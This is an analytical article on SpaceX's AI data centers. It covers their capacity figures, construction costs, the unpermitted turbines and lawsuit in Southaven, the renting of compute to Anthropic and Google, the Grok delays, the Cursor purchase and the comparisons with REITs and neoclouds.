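SpaceX reported 1.4 gigawatts of computing capacity at the end of June 2026, compared with 1.0 in March and 0.4 a year earlier. By 30 September it had 1.7 gigawatts, according to EconoTimes.

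SpaceX calculates these totals by multiplying the number of GPUs it has installed by the power each one needs, and calls the result "Nameplate Compute Draw". The totals don't measure actual electricity use, because a GPU counts in full even if it is switched off. They also leave out cooling, so the sites need more electricity than the figure shows when all the machines are busy.

Outside estimates of computing power capacity are somewhat lower than SpaceX's. Epoch AI put the power available to Colossus 2's computers at 490 megawatts in early April. Adding about 300 megawatts for Colossus 1 gives roughly 0.8 gigawatts, compared with SpaceX's 1.0. The same sum for June gives about 1.25 gigawatts, compared with SpaceX's 1.4.

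Neither gap shows that SpaceX exaggerated. Epoch AI (2026) reports that about 80% of its estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, and both gaps are smaller than that. But the June estimate is only partly independent, because Epoch AI took the size of the expansion from SpaceX's prospectus and then checked whether the site had enough cooling and turbines to support it. Satellite images can show the chillers outside the building but can't confirm which chips are inside.

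Musk's announcements have been much less reliable than the company's filings. On 17 January 2026 he wrote that Colossus 2 was operational as the "First Gigawatt training cluster in the world" and would reach 1.5 gigawatts in April. An article on the technology site 3DTested reproduced his post and reported that satellite images showed only about 350 megawatts of cooling. Epoch AI estimated that the site had 239 megawatts for its computers in January and 490 in April, and does not expect it to reach 1.5 gigawatts until February 2027.

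SpaceX repeated a version of the claim in its prospectus, calling xAI the first company to deploy a "coherent gigawatt-scale AI training cluster". "Coherent" means that the GPUs can work on one job as if they were a single machine. But SpaceX reached 1.0 gigawatt in March only by counting Colossus 1 and Colossus 2 together, and slow links between its campuses had reportedly hampered training across them. Amazon may have been the first to reach a gigawatt at a single location, its site in New Carlisle, Indiana, which Anthropic uses. Data Center Richness' *Data Centers 2026* notes that Epoch AI ranks the site first, although SemiAnalysis ranks it fourth.

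### Does SpaceX build more cheaply?

SpaceX told investors that Colossus 2 had cost "considerably" less per megawatt to build than industry benchmarks, but the published prospectus gives no figure. An earlier draft gave $2.7 million per megawatt, which Morningstar described as roughly a fourfold improvement on the benchmark. That implies a benchmark of about $11 million per megawatt.

SpaceX removed the number before publishing the document. A company might do this because it could not defend the figure or because it did not want competitors to see it, so the deletion alone is weak evidence of whether the number was right.

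The $2.7 million almost certainly left out the chips, and probably the power plant too. SpaceX lists construction and power infrastructure as separate costs elsewhere in the prospectus. In April 2026 it agreed to buy about $2 billion of mobile turbines, according to Cleanview, which is more than the $1.2 billion the draft figure implies for both clusters.

A data center with a grid connection doesn't need its own power plant, although it usually needs backup generators and pays monthly for electricity. A fair comparison would have to include what SpaceX spends on turbines and account for the money it saved by starting with existing buildings, which it may not find everywhere it wants to build.

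If the fourfold saving is real, it amounts to about $8 million per megawatt, but chips make up most of the cost of an AI data center. Epoch AI estimates that the first two clusters at Colossus 2 cost $18.6 billion, or about $38 million per megawatt. Building everything except the chips at a quarter of the normal price would reduce the total cost by about a fifth. SpaceX has less room to save on chips because it buys them from the same company as most of its competitors.

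Epoch AI's estimates aren't enough to establish whether SpaceX builds more cheaply. They come to about $38 million per megawatt at every stage of construction, which suggests that Epoch AI applied typical prices rather than SpaceX's actual bills. TechSpot reported that Epoch AI put Meta's Prometheus site in Ohio at $18 billion and about 691 megawatts, or $26 million per megawatt. This difference doesn't establish that SpaceX builds less cheaply than Meta, because the two sites may use different chips and their power figures may not measure the same thing.

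Speed is probably worth more to SpaceX than low construction costs. If Google's GPUs need 220 megawatts, its rent works out to about $4.2 million per megawatt each month. At that rate, opening two months earlier brings in as much as the entire saving of $8 million per megawatt. This is a good reason to rent turbines or pay workers extra, even when a slower method would be cheaper.

### Did SpaceX save time by not waiting for permits?

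Gas turbines emit nitrogen oxides, which contribute to smog, and smaller amounts of formaldehyde, which can cause cancer. Large turbines normally need an air permit, which can require equipment that reduces emissions. Residents and environmental groups argue that xAI got ahead of its competitors partly by running turbines first and dealing with permits later.

The dispute began in Memphis. Colossus 1 had a permit for 15 turbines, but aerial photographs showed as many as 35, according to Cleanview. Ontiveros and colleagues describe strong opposition in Memphis and present xAI's choice of Southaven for the next power plant as a way to avoid it. Epoch AI also suggests that xAI may have crossed the state line to get faster approval.

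Mississippi's environmental regulator let xAI run turbines in Southaven for up to 12 months without a permit because it treated them as mobile, since they stood on trailers. xAI had 18 turbines there in the summer of 2025 and 27 by the end of the year. The Southern Environmental Law Center, a nonprofit law group, argues that they count as stationary under federal law because they can't move under their own power.

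In March 2026 the regulator approved 41 permanent turbines totaling about 1.2 gigawatts, and the law center appealed the following month. The permit did not settle the dispute over the trailers, because it covers different machines. Cleanview found that xAI had not installed any of the permanent turbines by mid-May, while the number of temporary ones had grown to 59.

#### The lawsuit

The NAACP, a civil rights organization, sued in April with help from the Southern Environmental Law Center and Earthjustice, an environmental law group. The Clean Air Act lets private groups bring these citizen suits when they believe a company is breaking the law and regulators have not stopped it. Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX loses bid to dismiss lawsuit over xAI data center pollution* puts the alleged emissions at more than 5,000 tons of nitrogen oxides and 47 tons of formaldehyde a year.

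In May the NAACP asked the court for an emergency order that would stop xAI from running the turbines. The company replied that it needed them because its data centers "cannot currently function" on other power. That response shows how much an order could hurt SpaceX, but it doesn't address the complaint that xAI should have had permits before relying on the turbines.

The US Justice Department then sided with xAI and claimed the power to end the case. In October, Judge Debra Brown let the government join but rejected that claim, according to The Dispute Index's *DOJ's xAI dismissal power rejected in NAACP pollution suit* (2026). In Earthjustice's *Judge throws out U.S. DOJ attempt to deny communities' day in court* (2026), the plaintiffs' lawyers called citizen suits an "essential backstop" for communities when regulators fail to act.

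On 30 October Brown also refused xAI's request to dismiss the case. Ireland (2026), in *Mississippi Court Rejects SpaceX’s Bid to Toss Out Southaven Turbines Lawsuit*, reported that the court confirmed the NAACP's right to sue. According to Bot Mutiny's *xAI Loses Bid to Dismiss NAACP Turbine Lawsuit* (2026), Brown also rejected xAI's argument that citizen suits are unconstitutional and found that the turbines are not "mobile sources" under Mississippi's air pollution plan.

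Brown has not decided whether xAI broke the law. But the finding on mobile sources is a serious setback, because xAI ran the turbines without permits on the grounds that they were mobile. xAI had also tried to get the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, to pause the case, arguing that the US military relies on Grok for targeting.

The company also faces complaints about noise. In June, residents of Southaven proposed a class action claiming that the power plant has reduced their home values and quality of life, according to Law360's *XAI, SpaceX Sued Over Data Center Plant's 'Intrusive' Noises*.

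SpaceX presents on-site power as good for its neighbors. In its prospectus, it argues that its designs limit the effect on local electricity prices, and it promises to pay for any grid upgrades its data centers require. Making its own power does reduce competition with households for electricity, but people living near the turbines still put up with the exhaust and noise.

#### How much time did it save?

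Colossus 2 would have opened much later without the temporary turbines. xAI began clearing land at the end of February 2025 and did not receive the permanent permit until March 2026. By mid-May, more than 14 months after work began, it still had no permanent turbines. If it had waited for them, its first cluster would have taken about as long as the 15 months that SemiAnalysis gives for Oracle, Crusoe and OpenAI.

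That probably overstates the time saved, because xAI might have applied earlier or installed the permanent turbines sooner if it had not had the temporary ones. Still, they seem to explain much of its lead at this site. Companies that need permits before they start could not match the timetable just by working faster.

If SpaceX loses the case, the court could fine the company and let the turbines run until it gets permits. An order to switch them off would be much worse, because both xAI and Anthropic use Colossus 2 and the site had no grid connection in May. Even all 41 permanent turbines would supply only 1.2 gigawatts, less than the 1.5 gigawatts that Epoch AI expects the site's computers alone to need by February 2027.

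### Can SpaceX stay ahead?

xAI's building speed has been a serious competitive advantage, as Alderson argued, but leads in this industry don't last long. Epoch AI calculates that the record for the largest AI data center has doubled every seven months since Colossus 1 opened. Colossus 1 held the record for less than ten months before Amazon's site in New Carlisle passed it in June 2025, and Microsoft and Meta sites have also held the record.

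According to Cleanview, xAI's was the first major data center project to rely on behind-the-meter power, and many other companies have since adopted similar strategies. Competitors can also learn from the lawsuit and apply for permits earlier, although they would then save less time than xAI did.

SpaceX's early orders may give it an advantage for a while, because competitors can't use the turbines it has already bought or rented. Besides the Solaris machines and the $2 billion purchase, it has ordered five large turbines, with a total capacity of 1.9 gigawatts, from the South Korean manufacturer Doosan Enerbility. This advantage will shrink as manufacturers produce more turbines and utilities finish new connections.

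The next additions to Colossus 2 will be a better test of SpaceX's construction skills than the first clusters were. Epoch AI's June images show a half-finished roof on a third building, which suggests SpaceX is putting it up from scratch. Epoch AI expects the building to be complete in February 2027.

To reach its target of at least 13 gigawatts by the end of 2027, SpaceX would have to add capacity more than six times as fast as it did from March to September 2026. It added 0.7 gigawatts in that period, or about 0.12 a month, which brought its total to 1.7 gigawatts. Reaching 13 on time would require about 0.75 a month.

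For comparison, the largest planned data center that Epoch AI knows of is a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, which should reach about 2.3 gigawatts in the second quarter of 2028. SpaceX would need the equivalent of nearly five such sites in 15 months. Musk has allowed for some delays. SpaceX's 20-gigawatt target for power and cooling leaves room for perhaps a quarter of the projects to run late.

Even if SpaceX builds quickly, it could miss the 13-gigawatt target because it can't pay for the chips. Cape Fear Advisors estimates that meeting the target would cost at least $225 billion in 2027 alone. At Epoch AI's figure of $38 million per megawatt, adding 11 gigawatts would cost about $420 billion.

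SpaceX also plans to put data centers in orbit, where solar panels could power them almost continuously without turbines or a grid connection. It told investors in August that it expected to launch the first of its Starmind AI satellites in 2027. It eventually wants to add 100 gigawatts of computing power in orbit each year, which it estimates would require launching about a million metric tons a year, roughly 450 times what it launched in 2025. SpaceX warns in its prospectus that the technology may never be commercially viable. The Federal Communications Commission has asked for public comments on a proposal for up to a million satellites but has not authorized it, according to EconoTimes' *Musk Says SpaceX Could Add About 10 Gigawatts of Ground AI Capacity* (2026).

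## Is enough computing power left to train Grok?

SpaceX probably still has enough computing power to train Grok. By rough estimates, it has kept about as much as xAI had in April 2026, before the rentals began, and has rented out nearly all the capacity added since. Grok's worst problems also started before the rentals. But SpaceX could now be renting out every GPU that Grok's developers use, and by November Musk was pressing them to justify the cost.

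### Why was Colossus 1 hard to use for Grok?

In June, Bloomberg's unnamed sources blamed the site's mix of chips and its slow links to two campuses more than 10 miles away. 凤凰网's *SpaceX对外出租AI算力内幕曝光* (2026), a Chinese summary of Bloomberg's report, adds that ageing network equipment made the delays worse and that the newer campuses mostly had Blackwell chips. SpaceX decided that renting out the site was worth more than fixing it.

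These problems matter because a large training run repeatedly has to wait for its slowest group of GPUs. Each group gets its own batch of text and calculates how the model's parameters (its internal numbers) should change to improve its predictions. The groups then exchange their results, and all of them apply the same combined change before starting the next batch. A run repeats this cycle a huge number of times.

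Mixing old and new chips therefore wastes the new ones. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* (2026), a timeline of the site, lists about 150,000 H100s, 50,000 H200s and 30,000 Blackwell B200s. By Epoch AI's estimates, a B200 calculates about two and a half times as fast as an H100. If every chip gets the same amount of work, the B200s finish in two-fifths of the time the H100s take and sit idle for the rest. Engineers can give the older chips less work, but this complicates the software, and the chips also differ in how much memory they have.

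Slow links cause delays when the groups exchange results. A model with 6 trillion parameters, one of the sizes Musk has mentioned for Grok 5, can produce 6 trillion proposed changes in each cycle. At two bytes each, that is 12 terabytes. The distance was probably a smaller problem than the old equipment, because light crosses 10 miles of optical fiber in less than a tenth of a millisecond. Developers can also train across several sites by exchanging results less often, but that takes engineering work, and the model may learn less from each batch.

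Inference avoids most of these difficulties. One GPU or a small group can answer a user's question without waiting for the rest of the site, so the operator can send some questions to H100s and others to B200s. In May, *Musk's Colossus 1 AI supercomputer's inefficient mixed-architecture design* (Tom's Hardware) reported that Anthropic was using Colossus 1 for inference for this reason.

The same article's headline goes too far in claiming that Colossus 1 "couldn't be used to train Grok". xAI built the site to train Grok, and in February 2025 it reported running jobs on more than 150,000 of the GPUs there, according to Epoch AI. The site then had only H100s and H200s, which calculate at about the same speed. xAI made the mix more uneven in July 2025 by adding the B200s.

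虎嗅网's *合计700亿美元* (2026), which summarizes reporting by The Information, also says that the mixed chips had hampered Grok's training and that xAI had moved the training to Colossus 2. This supports Musk's statement in May that it had already moved.

However, the technical problems explain only why SpaceX rented out Colossus 1. When Anthropic announced the deal, Willison wrote that xAI was keeping the larger Colossus 2 for its own work, but added a correction on 11 June because Anthropic had taken capacity there too. Reflection AI then agreed to pay $150 million a month for GB300s at Colossus 2, according to Saleem's *SpaceX Rented Out Colossus 1 Over Its ‘Mish-Mash’ Of GPUs*. GB300s are among the best chips SpaceX has for training Grok.

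### Did Grok's users need the chips?

xAI could still have used Colossus 1 to answer Grok users' questions after the training moved. If Grok had had enough users, xAI would have had little computing power to rent out.

Grok had 117 million monthly users, according to a daily.dev summary of a TechCrunch article about SpaceX's prospectus. That figure is little help in estimating how many GPUs Grok needed, because Grok is built into X and someone who asks it one question a month counts as much as a programmer who uses it all day.

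Heavy users seem to have preferred other models. *Not ‘Used to Losing’* (Pearl, 2026) cites an April Bloomberg report that even xAI's staff often used Claude for programming. In Michigan Public's *SpaceX's revenue rises as its once-soaring stock price drifts back to Earth* (2026), Cory Johnson, a strategist at Epistrophy Capital Research, blamed the spare capacity on Grok's weak showing against its competitors.

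On the night before Anthropic's announcement, xAI said it would shut down Grok 4.1 Fast and several other models on 15 May, as Willison noted. AI companies regularly retire old models, but the timing suggests that xAI may have been freeing up machines for Anthropic.

SpaceX says demand has grown since then. In August its president, Gwynne Shotwell, told investors that customers' token use had tripled after the release of Grok 4.5 in July. SpaceX did not give the number of tokens, so the increase may have started from a low base.

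### How much has SpaceX kept?

SpaceX does not disclose how much computing power it keeps for itself. The estimates in the table are what SpaceX has installed minus what its tenants rent. The December column uses SpaceX's August forecast of just over 2 gigawatts by the end of the year.

| Gigawatts | 30 June 2026 | End of December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Installed | 1.40 | 2.00 |
| Anthropic's original order | 0.53 | 0.53 |
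| Anthropic's later orders | 0 | 0.46 |
| Google | 0 | 0.22 |
| Reflection AI | 0 | 0.04 |
| Left for SpaceX | 0.87 | 0.75 |

SpaceX's figures for its first clusters imply that each H100 needs about 1.3 kilowatts and each Blackwell GPU about 2 kilowatts. At those rates, Anthropic's original order needs about 0.32 gigawatts at Colossus 1 and 0.21 gigawatts at Colossus 2, and Google's 110,000 GPUs need about 0.22 gigawatts.

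Neither company has said how many GPUs Anthropic's later orders cover. They have said only that Anthropic's payments will rise by about $1.85 billion a month. Anthropic already had all of Colossus 1, so most of the additional GPUs are probably Blackwells. SemiAnalysis put the price of Blackwells for large customers at $10 to $12 per GPU-hour. At $11, the extra payments would cover about 230,000 GPUs, which need 0.46 gigawatts of power. The estimate for Reflection AI uses the same price.

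The June estimate is fairly solid, but the December one depends on forecasts. A price of $10 or $12 would change the remaining capacity by only about 0.05 gigawatts. Construction delays would matter more. If SpaceX delivered everything to its tenants but installed nothing after September, when it had 1.7 gigawatts, it would have only about 0.45 gigawatts left.

On these assumptions, Anthropic will be using about 1 gigawatt of SpaceX's computing power by the end of the year. That is more than SpaceX will have for Grok, X and Cursor combined.

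#### Is that less than before?

xAI and SpaceX had about 1 gigawatt to themselves in March, so in terms of power they have kept less. But Colossus 1 has mostly older chips, which do fewer calculations for each watt they use. Calculating speed is therefore a better measure of what Grok's developers lost.

In April, Epoch AI estimated that Colossus 1 and Colossus 2 together had the computing power of about 832,000 H100s. By mid-June, according to Epoch AI, Colossus 2 alone had at least 440,000 Blackwell GPUs. SpaceX had rented out all of Colossus 1 and about a quarter of Colossus 2, including about 105,000 Blackwell GPUs for Anthropic. The remaining 335,000 equal about 850,000 H100s, roughly what the two sites had together in April.

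The 0.75 gigawatts estimated for December would be enough for about 375,000 Blackwells, or 950,000 H100-equivalents. The capacity SpaceX keeps for itself would then have grown by perhaps 15% since April, while its installed power roughly doubled. These figures combine two sources that measure capacity differently, so the 15% could easily be zero or 30%, but in either case most of the growth went to tenants.

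Keeping the same amount of computing power may not be enough for xAI to catch up, because competitors keep adding more and Musk wants Grok to become much larger. In April he announced that Colossus 2 was training seven models at once, including one with 6 trillion parameters and one with 10 trillion, according to 凤凰网's *Grok 5，究竟能有多强？* (2026). Colossus 2 had about 220,000 GPUs at the time, an average of about 31,000 per model, and xAI could have used more.

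#### How much goes to training?

In August an analyst from the bank UBS asked how much of the capacity arriving in 2027 SpaceX would have to reserve for training Grok. Musk replied that he expected the share to fall over time and guessed it would be "maybe 10%". The rest would run Grok for its users or go to tenants.

Ten percent of 2 gigawatts would power about 100,000 Blackwell GPUs, which together are slightly slower than all of Colossus 1. That would be modest for training Grok 5, since a 6-trillion-parameter version would be twice the size of the models behind Grok 3 and Grok 4. Larger models generally need more calculations for each word of training data, though how many more depends on how much of the model is active at once.

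But if SpaceX reaches 10 gigawatts, the same 10% would be one gigawatt, slightly more than Epoch AI's estimate for all the computers at Colossus 2 in June. Grok's developers could still get far more computing power than they have today from a falling share, but only if SpaceX builds on schedule.

#### Has SpaceX promised to keep enough?

In its 3 June prospectus, SpaceX told investors that it had "sufficient capacity" to train and run its own models and to meet its obligations to Anthropic. It was referring only to the agreements it had signed with Anthropic in May. SpaceX disclosed the Google contract two days later, and Anthropic's monthly payments have since more than doubled.

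SpaceX also stressed that it could take capacity back, but it has since given up that right over Anthropic's machines until April 2027. The assurance may well have been accurate in June, but it is weak evidence about the situation in December.

### What was going wrong inside the lab?

xAI was losing researchers as well as giving up chips. Eight of its co-founders had left by June, along with many other senior staff, according to The Information's reporting as summarized by 虎嗅网. One unnamed person said that fewer than five people worked on pre-training in mid-May, compared with more than 20 a year earlier. Pre-training is the first and usually the largest stage of training, in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. A team that small would struggle to run several large training runs, however many GPUs it had.

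The team behind Grok Code, xAI's programming project, was also unstable. It had at least four leaders within months, and the last, Beibin Li, left in May. The team also lost two to three weeks of work when an employee moving data accidentally deleted important training material for the coding product.

#### Learning from Claude

xAI spent months training its coding models on Claude's answers, six people told The Information. This is called distillation: a developer collects a stronger model's answers and trains its own model to imitate them. It can be a cheap way to catch up, but a model that mainly imitates Claude is unlikely to overtake it.

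In January, co-founder Tony Wu told staff that Anthropic had cut off xAI's access to its models. Some engineers kept using them through personal accounts until Anthropic closed those too. Two people said that xAI also used Anthropic's models through an intermediary, Blackbox AI, as recently as mid-May. If that is right, xAI was still getting around Anthropic's restrictions after the two companies announced the Colossus 1 deal.

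These claims come from unnamed people. Musk testified in court that xAI had "partly" used OpenAI's models to train Grok, and said the practice was common in the industry. But neither he nor xAI has disclosed how much the company used Claude.

#### Starting again

Musk admitted in March that xAI "was not built right first time around" and wrote that he was rebuilding it from its foundations. According to The Information, he wanted the French AI company Mistral to help with pre-training and Cursor to help with post-training, the later stage in which developers teach a model to follow instructions and do particular tasks.

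The plan for Mistral failed when talks broke off within weeks of its executives' visit to xAI in mid-April. Devendra Chaplot, a founding engineer at Mistral, joined xAI but left in May after about a month.

xAI was also replacing the software that trains and runs its models. According to 凤凰网, Musk said in December that a team had spent about six to eight months rewriting it from scratch in C and C++, programming languages that give engineers close control over the hardware. Engineers who had worked on software for Starlink and the Starship rocket joined the effort. Better software could get more out of each GPU, but a rewrite this large can also delay new models.

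### How far behind is Grok?

Grok has been competitive before. SpaceX told investors that within two years of its first release, Grok had reached frontier-level scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions that experts wrote to test AI models.

Grok was still fairly close to the leading models in the summer of 2026. SpaceX planned to release Grok 4.5 to the public on 9 July after a trial with selected users, according to PYMNTS's *SpaceX Readies Expansion of Grok AI Model* (2026). In August the investor Tomasz Tunguz wrote that it ranked fourth on the Intelligence Index, which combines the results of several tests, and was within six points of the top model. That is a respectable result for a lab that had lost so many researchers. But a good average score doesn't mean that programmers prefer a model for long, complicated jobs, where Anthropic was strong.

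In late July, Musk expected Grok 4.6 around 7 August, followed within weeks by Grok 4.7 with 2.1 trillion parameters, according to *Elon Musk says Grok 4.6 is weeks away* (Mullick, 2026). A week later he told investors that Grok 4.6 would probably come the following week and Grok 4.7 in three or four weeks.

Grok 4.8 has taken longer than Musk expected. In September he described it as a 2.5-trillion-parameter model trained with the new C++ software, according to *Grok 4.8* (Schock, 2026). In mid-November he announced that some users were getting early access and that the model needed another week or two of work. That time passed without a full release. On 6 December Schock reported a rumor that the model would come out on 9 December, but SpaceX had not confirmed the date or any test results.

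Musk does not expect Grok 4.8 to take the lead. On 10 November, when someone on X asked whether it could beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, he replied that it was "not as good" and called Opus 5.5 a masterpiece. He has reason to praise his own product, so his remark is better evidence of Grok's weakness than the same remark from a competitor would be.

#### When will Grok 5 arrive?

SpaceX had not released Grok 5 by 7 December, according to 凤凰网. In November 2025, Musk said it would have 6 trillion parameters and understand text, images, audio and live video. He gave it about a 10% chance of reaching artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. He has also predicted it would be the smartest AI in the world on every measure.

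| When Musk or xAI gave a date | When they expected Grok 5 |
|---|---|
| Late 2025 | First quarter of 2026 |
| 4 August 2026 | Before the end of 2026 |
| 10 November 2026 | Perhaps in another two or three months |

The November estimate points to January or February 2027, almost a year after the original target. Grok 5 may also have changed. Musk has not said whether it will be the 6-trillion- or the 10-trillion-parameter model, and in August he added a plan to train it on all the data SpaceX has produced in about 25 years. He expects this to make Grok "by far the best engineer".

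xAI missed the original target while it still had all of Colossus 1 and Colossus 2 to itself. Renting out chips therefore can't explain the first delay, though it may have contributed to the later ones.

### Why did SpaceX buy Cursor?

SpaceX bought Cursor mainly to catch up with Anthropic and OpenAI in programming. It announced in June that it would use its option to buy the company, and it completed the $60 billion all-stock purchase in mid-August.

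Programming is a useful skill to train because automated tests can often check the result, which lets a developer score millions of attempts. Cursor sees what programmers ask for and how they revise their code, and SpaceX argued in its prospectus that this information would improve Grok. Cursor also has its own model, Composer, and many customers to whom SpaceX can offer Grok.

At a meeting around the time the deal closed, Musk told his new employees that Tesla and SpaceX dominated their markets but xAI had "fallen behind", and that he wasn't used to losing, according to five unnamed people who spoke to The Information. Pearl, who relayed their account, added that 45 Cursor employees had left since April, although the company's total staff had grown.

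SpaceX's purchase of Cursor is strong evidence that Musk had not given up on building AI models. SpaceX paid more for Cursor than the $52.7 billion it spent on data centers and other long-lived AI assets from January 2025 to September 2026. A company that only wanted to rent out data centers would not have needed a maker of programming tools. But Cursor was also a growing business that could make money even if Grok never became a leading model.

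Buying Cursor did not give Grok more chips. Cursor also uses Colossus 2, according to Epoch AI, so its models and Grok share the chips SpaceX has left after serving its tenants.

### Which AI projects did SpaceX cut?

SpaceX laid off about 60 people who worked on Grok Imagine, its image and video generator. They made up most of the team, according to The Information's *Elon Musk’s AI Group Guts Grok Video Generation Team*. Kitson (2026), in *Musk turns to selling rivals compute as AI efforts stagnate*, dates the team's breakup to September.

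The New York Times reported on 23 November that Musk had told staff SpaceX was falling behind in AI, and that teams had to justify their use of GPUs every week. He pressed technical staff to care more about "revenue per GPU" than about test scores, according to Kitson's summary of the newspaper's findings. He also briefly renamed an engineers' group chat "Sell Compute Because We Can't Compete", according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Reportedly Renamed SpaceX AI Engineers' Group Chat* (2026). He may have meant the name as a joke or a provocation, but it fits what he was telling staff about Grok.

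Revenue per GPU is a demanding standard because rental prices are so high. Google is due to pay about $8,400 a month for each GPU. If SpaceX could find another tenant at that price, a Grok team using 10,000 GPUs would have to justify about $84 million a month in lost rent. Video generation is an obvious target for cuts, since it uses a lot of computing power and many users expect to pay little or nothing for it.

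Training looks even worse by this measure because a model earns nothing until it is finished. Training Grok 5 on 100,000 GPUs for three months would mean giving up about $2.5 billion in rent at the same price. If Musk applied the rule strictly, SpaceX would never train a large model, but he can exempt training and may have done so.

None of the reports show that the chips Grok Imagine had been using went to Anthropic or Google. SpaceX may have given them to the teams working on Grok 4.8 and Grok 5. Kitson reports that SpaceX moved staff from another project, Digital Optimus, to Grok's core functions, which suggests Musk was concentrating on the main model. But SpaceX still had to deliver capacity to Anthropic through December, so it also had a reason to free chips for its tenants.

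### Did the rentals hold Grok back?

The order of events suggests that Grok's troubles led to the rentals more than the other way round. By the time Anthropic's deal became public in May, xAI had lost much of its research staff and missed the first deadline for Grok 5, and Musk had already said he was rebuilding the lab. Moving training to Colossus 2 then left xAI with a site it did not need for Grok's users. Two months after renting out that site, SpaceX released a model that came fourth on a broad set of tests. Most of the model's training may have happened before the rentals, but they did not stop its release.

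The argument that renting leaves too little computing power for Grok has become stronger since the summer. SpaceX has rented out many of its newest chips, and most of the computing capacity it added recently has gone to tenants. It also gave up all of Colossus 1, which could have answered questions for Grok's users while Colossus 2 trained new models. Both jobs now probably have to share the chips SpaceX has kept at Colossus 2, so heavier use of Grok can leave fewer for training.

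Still, there is no public evidence that a lack of chips delayed Grok 4.8 or Grok 5. The software rewrite and the loss of experienced researchers are equally plausible causes, and more GPUs would not have fixed either quickly. A company desperate for chips would also have been unlikely to accept fixed periods when it could not take them back.

Some of the rent may be paying for another attempt at a leading model, but SpaceX could have afforded one without it. The company had about $100 billion in cash and securities at the end of June and paid for Cursor with shares. The rent matters more for persuading investors, who would otherwise have seen large losses from a lab that was behind its competitors.

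If Grok 5 comes out early in 2027 and is popular, SpaceX could face a worse GPU shortage than it has had so far. Inference would require many GPUs, and until at least April they would have to come from the capacity SpaceX has kept or from newly built capacity.

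## Can one company be both a landlord and a frontier lab?

A company can rent out computing power and still train leading AI models, as Google does. SpaceX is more like a neocloud such as CoreWeave than a REIT, because its tenants pay mostly for chips and very little for buildings. Compared with CoreWeave, it controls more of its own sites, and its customers can leave much sooner.

### Could SpaceX's data centers be a REIT?

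Alderson meant "datacentre REIT" as a comparison, not a legal description, but the legal conditions help show where the comparison fails. A US REIT pays no company tax on the income it distributes to shareholders. To qualify, it must get at least 75% of its gross income from real estate, hold at least 75% of its assets in real estate and distribute at least 90% of its taxable income, according to PolicyRisk's *Real Estate Investment Trusts (REITs)*. The law firm MoFo's *Frequently Asked Questions About Real Estate Investment Trusts* adds that at least 95% of income must come from real estate or certain other sources, such as dividends and interest. A company that fails a test loses its REIT status for several years unless an exception applies.

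The SEC's *Investor Bulletin* notes that some REITs own only data centers. The best known, Equinix and Digital Realty, supply the building, electricity, cooling and security, and their customers generally bring their own servers.

A site like Colossus would fail the asset test. By the estimates discussed earlier, an AI data center costs about $38 million per megawatt, of which about $11 million is for everything except the chips. Even if all of that $11 million counted as real estate, it would be less than 30% of the total.

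SpaceX's rent would fail the income test by more. A REIT can count the rent for equipment that comes with a building only if the equipment accounts for no more than 15% of the rent under that lease. *Neoclouds*, from the newsletter measuredai, describes two leases in which the landlord doesn't supply the chips. Ionic Digital rents a site in Texas to the neocloud Nscale for a price that works out to about $90 a month per kilowatt of computing power, and WhiteFiber gets about $157 from Nscale in North Carolina. Google pays SpaceX roughly $4,200 with the chips included, which suggests that equipment accounts for far more than 15% of SpaceX's rent.

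These prices cover different things. Nscale pays for construction and maintenance at the Texas site, for example, while SpaceX supplies ready-to-use machines. But the comparison suggests that a landlord's ordinary rent would be only 2% to 4% of what Google pays. Nearly all the rest is for the chips and keeping them running.

A REIT can own a taxable subsidiary for business that doesn't qualify, but its shares in such subsidiaries can make up no more than 25% of its assets. A business whose main asset is GPUs would far exceed that limit. SpaceX could in principle put its land and buildings into a separate REIT, but most of the rent would still go to the company that owned the chips.

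The payout rule would be easier to meet at first, since a company with little taxable profit has little to distribute. But once the rentals earned large profits, SpaceX would have to give most of them to shareholders and raise new money for each data center.

### Who is left with the old chips?

A landlord's building can last for decades, so how quickly GPUs go out of date doesn't much matter to its owner. Ionic's lease with Nscale runs for 10.5 years, and the rent rises by 3% a year after the fifth. Nscale plans to install about 104,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips at the site, and will bear the loss if, as is likely, they become obsolete well before the lease ends.

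Ionic's main risk is that Nscale stops paying. Nvidia has therefore guaranteed the first five years of rent, up to $860.3 million. Microsoft, which is due to use the chips, can take over the lease if Nscale becomes insolvent.

Neoclouds are more exposed to a fall in GPU rental prices. measuredai found that they typically sign leases of 10 to 15 years and fill the buildings with GPUs that command premium prices for only two to five years. At the end of March 2026, CoreWeave operated from 49 data centers and leased almost all of them. It owned the GPUs, so a fall in their rental value would leave it with both ageing chips and long leases.

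CoreWeave reduces this risk by getting customers to commit for years. At the end of March it had $99.4 billion of contracted sales still to deliver, including work for Meta under an agreement that runs through 2032. That month it borrowed $8.5 billion at about 5.9% interest to buy GPUs, using the Meta contract as security. Nvidia has also agreed to buy $6.3 billion of CoreWeave's services through 2032, which would absorb some of the capacity CoreWeave can't sell elsewhere. Even so, Microsoft alone provided about 67% of CoreWeave's revenue in 2025.

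Hyperscalers own their chips too, but they have more ways to use them. Google can move older chips to its own products or rent them to smaller customers. It also gets long commitments from large tenants. *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic has promised Google at least about $114.5 billion through July 2033. If Anthropic spends less than the minimum, it generally has to pay the difference.

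| | Data-center REIT (Digital Realty) | Neocloud (CoreWeave) | Hyperscaler (Google) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it owns | Buildings, power and cooling equipment | GPUs, but few buildings | Chips, many of its buildings and some chip designs |
| Large contracts | Often 10 to 15 years | Several years | About seven years with Anthropic |
| Who bears the risk of ageing chips | The tenant | CoreWeave, once its customers' contracts end | Google, with some protection from minimum payments |

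SpaceX is most like a neocloud because it rents a running GPU service to a few very large customers, so Peers's May comparison with CoreWeave was better than Alderson's with a REIT. But SpaceX controls more of its operation than a neocloud does. It runs its own data centers and power plant, whereas none of the six neoclouds that measuredai profiled expects to have power at its own gigawatt-scale campus before 2027.

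Crusoe comes closest among the six. It has bought or ordered 155 gas turbines and other generators, with a total capacity of about 3.8 gigawatts. But at its best-known site, the Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, Oracle supplies the chips for OpenAI. Crusoe also sold 92.3% of the venture that owns the campus. SpaceX has kept far more of the possible profit and risk from its sites.

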